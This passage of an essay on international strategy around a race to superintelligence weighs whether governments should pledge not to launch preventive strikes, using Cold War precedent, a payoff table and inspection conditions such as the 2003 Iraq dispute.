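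Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint, that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession. They say the United States would be doing it for its own benefit, because a war with a near-equal would do it severe harm even if it won. At points in the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment will force a choice between attacking and surrendering. He may be right, but a pledge that works only if progress is gradual will not reassure someone who expects it to be sudden.

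The argument is partly about whether an attack would succeed. In the table row where a strike loses 250, a government gives up nothing by promising not to strike, however real the threat. In the rows where a strike gains 1,450, the promise would be reckless, and the government would probably break it. A promise is most useful between those extremes, where the consequences of breaking it can change a close decision.

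A government could make its promise lapse if the rival refused inspection. The rival would then have a reason to let inspectors in, and a refusal would be evidence of what it was building. But someone would have to decide what counted as a refusal, and in 2003 the members of the Security Council could not agree whether Iraq was cooperating.
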